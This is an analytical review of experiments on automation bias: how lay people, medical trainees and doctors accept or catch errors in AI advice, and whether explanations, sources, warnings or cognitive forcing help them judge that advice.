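Whether people accept a wrong answer depends on how plausible the error is and how much they know about the subject, which is evidence against the view that they accept answers with minimal scrutiny. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues on reporting illegal posts, an irrelevant suggestion misled people far less than a nearly correct one did. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, readers likewise found major fabrications easier to notice than minor ones.

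In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, undergraduates answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On a question they were unsure about, people who had received no feedback on earlier answers ended up agreeing with the model 89 per cent of the time, and whether the model was right made no detectable difference. In a later experiment, the model argued against the correct answer each person had been most confident in. Among people who received no feedback, 38 to 48 per cent switched to the wrong answer after a conversation, depending on the model's earlier record. When the model stated the wrong answer without arguing for it, 16 to 19 per cent switched.

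People who were sure of their answer mostly kept it when they saw only a contrary verdict, so they did not accept just any AI output. Many of those who changed their answer in conversation had listened to an argument and found it convincing, which is a different problem from not thinking. Everyone had answered beforehand, though, which may have made them more resistant.

People took the model's record into account when feedback let them see it. With feedback, 67 per cent gave up a right answer they had been confident in after a conversation with a model that had been right four times in a row, compared with 21 per cent if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference.

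Reasonable deference does not explain one result well. In the first experiment, some participants had just learned that the model was wrong on four questions in a row. When it then disagreed with them on a question they were unsure about, they still switched to its answer 61 per cent of the time. Each question had only two options, so if the model was always wrong, the opposite of its recommendation was always right, and people should have chosen that. This group had only 37 people, and the researchers estimate that about 40 per cent of participants across the whole experiment would have switched anyway. But the excess is statistically significant, and it looks more like surrender, or at least a weakness for fluent argument, than anything in the film experiments.

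### Wrong advice from a person

If people would accept the same wrong answer from another person, nothing specific to AI can explain why they accept it. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. That comparison is weak because people in the advice research had already made an estimate to defend, while many of the film participants had no answer at all.

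The last experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants discussed questions with either the model or another participant, knowing only that they were talking to "an advisor". On the final question, the model persuaded people of a wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, and human advisers did so 33 per cent of the time. Human advisers had to argue for whichever answer they were assigned, even if they thought it was false. When they argued for a wrong answer they had given earlier themselves, they succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

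The model also wrote messages about four times as long and composed its own arguments, so its advantage may have come from what it wrote. Of the participants with a human adviser, 53 per cent believed that they were talking to an AI, and they were persuaded at about the same rate as those who guessed correctly (51 against 47 per cent). This suggests that the belief mattered little. But people formed that belief partly from the messages, so this comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

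A cleaner test could use the saved answers from the film experiments. Researchers would show three random groups the same wrong answers, telling one group that they came from a chatbot, another that they came from a fellow participant and the third that they came from someone who knows the film well. A fourth group would see no advice, and everyone could say "I don't know". If people said this as rarely with a fellow participant's answers as with the chatbot's, then seeing any answer would be enough to stop them from saying it. If they followed the chatbot and the film expert equally often but the fellow participant less, they would probably be judging sources by how much they expect them to know.

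If participants followed the chatbot more than any other source, the result would still be ambiguous, because they might expect it to be right more often. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask participants beforehand how often they expect each source to be right, or tell them how often it is. People who defer for good reasons should follow a source, whether a chatbot or a person, much more when it is described as right on nine questions out of ten than when it is described as right on one. People who surrender to AI would follow the chatbot about equally often in both cases.

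## Experiments with doctors and other trained users

The people who answered puzzles and film questions had no special training in those tasks. Most of the research on whether expertise protects people from a model's errors involves doctors, who have years of training in diagnosis.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

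| Radiologists | Accuracy, right suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Bias score when the suggestion was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists rated between two and three correctly on average, and the very experienced ones between five and six. Experience therefore more than doubled the correction rate, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only with a reliable system could easily miss the difference between them.

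The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so there is no unassisted baseline, and some of the drop may be due to harder images. Rating a mammogram is also partly a matter of judgement. Even when the suggested rating was correct, radiologists chose a different one about a fifth of the time. Some wrong suggestions may only have swayed radiologists who were already undecided between neighbouring categories.

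In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with an AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable without the AI but only 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. The three groups were almost level without the AI, so the experienced readers' advantage was that they were better at resisting its false alarms. But each percentage comes from 30 ratings, probably by only three readers.

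Experience may help less when the AI overlooks something, because a radiologist can't apply what she knows to a part of the image she has barely looked at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on an eye-tracking study, says that the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed them. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This resembles the weak form of automation bias, in which a person never consults the contrary evidence.

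### Residents at two stages of training

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested only 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. All 20 read 15 written cases, which ChatGPT had drafted and two radiologists had checked, and chose a BI-RADS rating and a next step, such as a biopsy.

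Each case had two versions, identical except for the AI's estimate of the cancer risk and its interpretation. One estimate agreed with the radiologists, and the other was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one randomly chosen version of each case.

| | Right next step, right estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

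On the cancer cases, early residents chose the right next step 23 times out of 25 when the AI's estimate was right and 12 out of 25 when it was wrong. Even with a right estimate, they gave only 44 per cent of these cases the right BI-RADS rating, so they probably relied heavily on the AI for the 23 right choices.

The advanced residents trusted the AI selectively rather than simply ignoring it. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence in its estimates was 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were wrong. For early residents, the medians were 4 and 3. They had some sense that the wrong estimates were worse, but many still chose the wrong next step.

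This is much stronger protection than Dratsch and colleagues found, possibly because ChatGPT wrote each description to fit a diagnosis. A resident who knew the terminology could see that a wrong estimate contradicted the text, whereas a real image leaves more room for doubt. The study also cannot separate the effect of the breast-imaging rotation from that of extra years in training, and it had no group without AI.

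### The trial with AI-trained doctors

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The study ran between June and August 2025, and each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o (a version of ChatGPT), and could also use conventional reference sources.

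The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unaltered and 22 to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

For each patient, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. The findings, final choice and next steps earned one point for a partly correct or reasonable response and two for the best one. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, and the researchers converted the points into a percentage.

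*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the trial, gives these results:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

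These averages apparently include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those cases, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the three cases where they appeared. If they also had no effect on the 30 per cent of doctors who did not consult ChatGPT, they lowered the scores of those who did by about 40 points.

First-choice accuracy is easier to interpret than the reasoning score, which is not a count of missed errors. A doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis may also lose points for the evidence and the next steps, and one who ranks the right diagnosis second still gets some credit.

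The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to errors in the advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant received it. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference between them includes the loss of good advice as well as any harm from bad advice.

The trial appears to have passed peer review since the preprint, because Sánchez includes it among the nine main studies in his review and accepts only peer-reviewed studies as primary data. He labels a finding a "signal" if it comes from a single study or from a trial that lacks the necessary comparison group, and treats it as a hypothesis that needs further testing. That seems right for this trial, because its effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it comes from six cases and 44 doctors.

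### Assistants that make their own mistakes

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested doctors with an AI assistant whose errors occurred naturally. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, based on cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The assistant listened and proposed diagnoses, and a computer decided at random for each consultation whether the doctor could see them. The assistant still produced diagnoses when the doctor couldn't see them, so consultations where the doctor saw its errors can be compared with consultations where the doctor didn't.

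The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched what the assistant considered likely.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions visible | 73 of 89 (82%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Suggestions hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant 40 per cent of the time even when they could not see its suggestions. The rate rose to 57 per cent when they could see them, but the increase was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

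Doctors agreed with the assistant's suggestions more often when they could see them, and the increase was about the same whether the suggestions were right or wrong. In signal detection terms, d' was about 0.6 with the suggestions hidden and 0.7 with them visible, while c rose from about 0.1 to 0.5. Doctors seem to have become more willing to accept the assistant's diagnosis without becoming much better at judging it. They still benefited overall, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent.

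The assistant's only input was the conversation, which the doctor directed. A doctor who pursued a wrong idea might therefore have given the assistant answers that supported it, then seen the same idea on the screen as if it were a second opinion. This would make shared mistakes more common than with advice written beforehand. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

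In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors also faced errors that a model made on its own. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could revise their answers after seeing those of a language model called CORA, with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

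The doctors' RAIR was 64.3 per cent and their RSR 64.6 per cent. These ratios imply a d' of about 0.7 and a c of almost zero. So when the doctors disagreed with CORA, they had some ability to tell which answer was right, and no general tendency to switch to CORA's answer or keep their own.

But the dermatologists corrected only about a third of CORA's errors. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the doctors had started with the right answer, and they kept it in 31. In the other 44, they had started with a wrong answer and never found the right one. They corrected 31 of the 92 errors, or 34 per cent. Even if they had kept the right answer every time they started with it, they would have corrected only 52 per cent.

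### Lay people, students and doctors on the same task

In a *Nature Medicine* paper of August 2026, Xu and colleagues directly compared people with different amounts of training. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, says that nearly 800 people used a dermatology AI that explained its diagnoses. With explanations, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and fell by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Primary-care doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to the AI when it was wrong more than experienced doctors did, which suggests that textbook knowledge without much practice protects only partly against wrong advice.

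The doctors resisted the AI less when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. Chanda and colleagues always asked dermatologists for their own answer first, so these dermatologists might correct fewer errors in a clinic where the AI's diagnosis is already on the screen.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied people with even less clinical experience. After a lecture on the strengths and limits of AI, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The sample was large, but the exercise used only one case. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students with the lowest initial scores improved most, but they also had the most room to improve. The study also had no comparison group that ranked the diagnoses again without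 the chatbot.

Students whose accuracy rose and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings do not show this, because a student can correctly report that the AI changed her mind without saying whether she thinks the change was for the better.

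Expertise can also make people reject good advice. He et al. cite earlier research by Logg et al. in which experts discounted algorithmic advice more than lay people did. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. Either the doctors did not use good answers from GPT-4 or their own prompts produced worse ones.

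### Knowledge, experience with AI and self-assessment

Expertise can mean knowing the subject, knowing how AI models fail, or knowing the limits of one's own ability. Each kind can affect reliance on a model differently.

Subject knowledge is the best-supported factor. It makes a person more likely to have been right alone in cases where the model is wrong, and it helps them notice when an output contradicts the evidence. The advanced residents probably benefited in both ways. However, researchers cannot randomly assign people to have ten years of practice, and experienced doctors may also differ from beginners in age, confidence and familiarity with computers. Small samples make it hard to adjust for these differences.

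There is less evidence on experience with AI. Learning where a particular model fails may be more useful than general lessons about language models. For example, someone could tell the insurance clerk that her model misreads handwriting. To test this, researchers could give some doctors feedback on a model's past errors, give others the same amount of practice without feedback, and then compare how well the two groups judge new outputs.

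In a study by He and colleagues, lay people answered logic questions with AI advice and, after each batch of six, estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score relied on the AI less than those whose estimates were accurate. Overrating themselves may therefore protect people from wrong advice, but it may also lead them to reject right advice.

This result is partly circular. The researchers subtracted each participant's actual score from their own estimate of it, and both referred to answers given after the advice. The AI was right more often than wrong, so a participant who often ignored it would tend to score lower and so be more likely to count as overestimating. The apparent overconfidence may therefore be a result of low reliance as well as a possible cause. Asking participants to assess themselves on earlier questions, answered without AI advice, would avoid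 this problem.

He and colleagues also gave some participants a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial made self-assessments more accurate. In the abstract, the researchers say it made reliance more appropriate among people who had overrated themselves, but in the introduction they call the improvement limited and not statistically significant. Among people who had underrated themselves, reliance became less appropriate. The researchers suggest that these people may have come to think they were better than the AI once they learned how well they had done.

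It is unclear whether this applies to professionals. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians can be overconfident too and may dismiss a correct alert that conflicts with their first impression.

### The dominance of medicine

Most experiments with trained users involve doctors, and much of the medical research is in radiology and dermatology. This is probably because researchers can obtain standard cases with agreed diagnoses and can classify doctors by years of training. The results may not apply equally to other professions. A programmer can run doubtful code, and a lawyer can look up a case that a model cites, but a radiologist often has to rely on her own reading of the image.

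In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the correction rate for silent defects was close to the dermatologists' rate, but silent defects are unusually hard to notice, so the similarity means little. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports an overall gain, which does not show whether legal expertise helped reviewers resist the assistant's errors. A finance study could show trainees, experienced analysts and lay people credit reports containing the same planted errors, with an unassisted group at each level.

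### What a vignette leaves out

A vignette is a short written case that usually contains all the information the doctor will get. In practice, a doctor can examine the patient again, order a test or see that a treatment is not working, so she may correct an error days after accepting it. None of these experiments would record that correction. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors could ask simulated patients questions but could not order scans or laboratory tests.

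Colleagues can catch errors too. In the Swedish screening programme that Sánchez describes, two readers normally examine each mammogram. A second reader helps most if she has not seen the same AI suggestion, since otherwise both may make the same mistake. In Skitka's flight simulator study, having a second crew member did not reduce errors.

Liability could make doctors check an AI model's advice more or less carefully. A doctor who may have to defend a missed cancer in court has more reason to check than a volunteer who loses a few points, and paying people for accuracy made them consult the chatbot less in the film experiments. But a doctor may also feel safer following a system that her hospital approved than overruling it. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists diffusion of responsibility among the causes of automation bias, along with time constraints, fatigue and financial incentives that favour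 speed. Qazi and colleagues gave participants a single 75-minute session, with an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A doctor at the end of a long shift might check less than their participants did.

Research in real clinics gives a more favourable picture of AI assistance overall. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard reading by two people. With AI support, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and 80.5 per cent of all cancers instead of 73.8 per cent. Specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) was 98.5 per cent in both groups. These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, who made 30 per cent of the later suggestions wrong to see how radiologists would respond, because an AI can improve screening overall even if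 radiologists often follow it when it errs. The MASAI totals do not show how often radiologists followed incorrect AI suggestions.

Short experiments also treat expertise as fixed. In a before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. If AI did cause it, doctors may gradually lose the skill they need to catch its errors, as Bainbridge warned about control-room operators.

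## Experiments on explanations, sources and warnings

Experience takes years to acquire, so many researchers have tried to help people catch errors by changing what they see or do when a model answers. Such a change may improve discrimination (a higher d') or only make people more suspicious of every output (a lower c), as the banner on the clerk's screen did.

### Explanations that raise acceptance

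The most popular remedy has been to have the AI explain its recommendation, in the hope that people would notice bad reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations improved people's decisions in early experiments only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best combination of the two. With such an AI, anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their accuracy, including an explanation they don't read.

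Their own experiments avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were the LSAT questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed and two other sets. Explanations brought no improvement and only made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right.

### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found a task where explanations did help. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first experiment saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

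People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. Seeing the route made no difference in the smallest mazes, which were 10 squares wide. The result for medium mazes was inconclusive. The estimated effect was about half that in the largest mazes, but the data were compatible with anything from no effect to one slightly larger than in the largest mazes.

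Another experiment replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right"). These contain the same information, but people have to trace them through the maze step by step. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as people who had no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people choose whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. Their argument is verbal, but simple arithmetic gives the same predictions. Let $V$ be what a right answer is worth to the person, $p$ the chance that the model is right, $a$ the chance that the person is right alone, $e$ the cost of solving the maze alone and $k$ the cost of checking the explanation. If a check always reveals an error, and the person then solves the maze herself, the expected values of her three options are

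$$\text{accept} = pV \qquad \text{solve alone} = aV - e$$

$$\text{check} = pV - k + (1-p)(aV - e)$$

Checking is therefore better than accepting when

$$(1-p)(aV - e) > k$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 50 pence, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, and a person working alone is right 90 per cent of the time. Solving a small maze costs her 2 pence of effort, and solving a large one costs 20 pence. Checking a highlighted route costs 1 penny in the small maze and 3 pence in the large one, while checking written directions costs 3 pence and 10 pence respectively.

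| Value in pence | Accept | Solve alone | Check highlighted route | Check written directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 40 | 43 | 47.6 | 45.6 |
| Large maze | 40 | 25 | 42 | 35 |

In the small maze, accepting the model's answer is the worst option, so the user catches the model's errors with or without an explanation. In the large maze, the user does best to accept the answer when there is no explanation. The highlighted route makes checking worthwhile, but the written directions do not.

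The same condition implies that people will check less as models improve. If the model in the large maze were right more than 88 per cent of the time, checking even the highlighted route would no longer be worth the effort. An explanation that protects people from a mediocre model's errors may therefore go unread when the model is good, unless errors are serious enough to raise $V$.

Another experiment varied $V$ directly by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved correctly. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. They also again accepted fewer when the route was highlighted.

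All these comparisons cover only wrong suggestions, so d' can't be calculated from them. But in the largest mazes, the highlighted route also raised overall accuracy. Four out of five suggestions were right, so people could not have improved just by rejecting suggestions more often, whether right or wrong.

The researchers also tested how far they could reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But the blue line appeared only when the AI was wrong, and nobody could build such an alarm for a real model without already knowing which of its answers were wrong.

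### Explanations that allow verification

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. In their view, it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached that answer. In a maze task, for example, a highlighted route is useful because following it to the exit is much quicker than searching the maze. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

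Most explanations in the research instead show which words or figures influenced the model most, as the highlighting in the hotel-review experiment did. If the model calls a review fake because of the word "luxury", the reader learns why it gave that verdict but still doesn't know whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. People and AI together also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three, a recommendation with a confidence score and no explanation achieved the same. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already public. The experiments also differed in much more than their explanations, and a maze or a trivia question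 may suit collaboration for other reasons.

Verification may also be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has none.

The effort of checking explains why many explanations make no difference, but not why some make people accept more wrong advice, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. People could ignore an explanation that takes too long to check. Fok and Weld cite evidence that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust, as do Vasconcelos and colleagues. An explanation thus seems to make the answer more persuasive, though it may also make checking easier. In the large mazes, the easier checking evidently had the stronger effect because the highlighted route exposed every error, but a language model's explanation of a wrong answer usually supports the error.

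### Explanations and sources from a language model

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both effects in one experiment. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers, half of them right, attributed to a fictitious language model called Theta. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations, including arguments for the wrong answers.

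The last two columns are calculated from the percentages, with rejection of a wrong answer as the hit.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

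Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly.

Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the model's output. They raised c by about 0.25, with or without sources, and had no consistent effect on d'. Sources improved discrimination, raising d' by 0.48 without an explanation and by 0.27 with one, and hardly changed c. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a reader can check a claim against a source but usually has no way to check a paragraph of plausible assertions.

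The improvement was modest. People were right on about 53 per cent of questions overall with sources alone, compared with 45 per cent when they saw only the answer.

The sources in this experiment came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Kim and colleagues found that all of them were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate, but they cite an evaluation of similar search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Such sources would presumably help less. They might also make people who do not open them more likely to accept wrong answers, since several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

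Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked one in all four answers that had them. When the model was wrong, people were right only 37.0 per cent of the time even if they clicked, compared with 24.2 per cent if they had links but did not click and 19.5 per cent if they had no links. Opening a source seems to have helped, but people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

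Sources also increased the time people spent on each question. When answers had no explanations, the increase was about 11 seconds if the model was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. It was probably larger for wrong answers because people had to resolve the conflict between the answer and the source. If people behaved the same way with a model that was wrong on 10 questions out of 100, they would spend about 22 more minutes in total with sources and correct one more of the ten errors. They would also accept five or six more right answers, but the evidence for this gain is weaker because it was not statistically significant by itself.

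Explanations made hardly any difference to the time people took. But when the model was wrong and gave no sources, only 27.6 per cent of people who saw an explanation would have liked to ask a follow-up question, compared with 65.3 per cent of those who saw only the answer. Outside an experiment, people can discover errors by asking follow-up questions, so explanations may do more harm in ordinary use than these acceptance rates suggest.

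### Contradictions and expressions of doubt

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. Contradictions were the only kind of error in these explanations that readers could check without consulting another source. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions on which they occurred. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

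A model's output can also signal uncertainty, either in words ("I'm not certain, but") or by highlighting the least certain parts of an answer. Kim and colleagues report, from several studies of these methods, that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on models appropriately and others do not. These signals can directly help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appear more often with wrong answers. A disclaimer under every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it can help only if it prompts people to check.

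### Visible reasoning

Many language models now show a step-by-step account of how they reached an answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such accounts on 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct the model's errors.

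Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their data on how often radiologists followed the model suggest a different explanation.

| Format | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
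|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases in which the accompanying explanation was right and cases in which it was wrong. For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis at the top.)

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the plain output. If the reasoning helped them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, it did so only by leading them to accept more of the right ones.

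Some of the 7.2-point gain probably came from GPT-4 being more accurate when asked to reason step by step. It got 16 of 20 cases right instead of 15, and that one extra case could account for up to five of the points. After the researchers adjusted for whether each output was right, the step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the plain diagnosis (p = 0.016). It had no significant effect when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

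The list of five led radiologists to follow far more wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. But the model's errors differed between formats, so another possible explanation is that the list put more tempting mistakes at the top.

The reasoning also averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain output. By the argument about the effort of checking, it is worth reading only if it exposes errors with less effort than looking at the scan again. Radiologists can compare each step with the scan and their own knowledge, which lay people could not do.

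### Pointing to likely errors

A system can mark the outputs or passages most likely to be wrong, rather than leaving people to find errors in an explanation. The consulting firm Accenture tried this by giving its own business researchers a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in text from a language model. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the people who ran the experiment, reports that the highlighting increased accuracy without significantly increasing the time participants took.

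Higher overall accuracy could hide the fact that readers have stopped checking the passages the tool did not mark, just as the students in Skitka's flight simulator missed events that the aid did not announce. Suppose a reader without highlighting catches 40 per cent of the errors in a report. With highlighting, she catches 90 per cent of the marked errors but only 20 per cent of the unmarked ones. If the tool marks seven errors out of ten, she catches 6.9 on average instead of four, although her detection rate for the other three has halved. If it marks fewer than about 29 per cent of the errors, she does worse than with no highlighting. Researchers testing highlighting therefore need to report separately how many marked and unmarked errors people catch, along with how often they change marked passages that were right.

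Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about whole answers in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their earlier trial. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI assessed six fictitious patients, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors, this time for every doctor. As a nudge, the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Each rating had a traffic-light colour and was calculated by averaging ratings from three language models from different families.

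Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference on the three patients with sound recommendations, it raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. But a green light may also have encouraged doctors to use sound recommendations, in which case part of the gain came from that and not from catching errors. The overall score can't show which of these happened, or whether the lights led doctors to reject any good advice.

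The two parts of the nudge should also affect doctors differently. The benchmark figure was the same for every patient, so on its own it could mostly change how readily doctors accepted advice in general. The traffic light varied by case, so it could help them decide which recommendations to doubt. To separate the effects, researchers would need groups that saw only one of the two.

A doctor who rejects a recommendation because of a red light may be following the three rating models instead of ChatGPT, without examining the recommendation more closely. This still helps the patient when the ratings are right, but it can mislead the doctor when they are wrong. Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect, because they replace an answer that a good model would have got right. Models may rate each other's natural errors too highly if they tend to make the same mistakes. A stricter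 trial would include natural errors with a green light and sound recommendations with a red one.

### Making people think first

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which makes people engage with a question before they can accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it reduced acceptance of right advice as well as wrong. Greater suspicion would produce this result, though people may also have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

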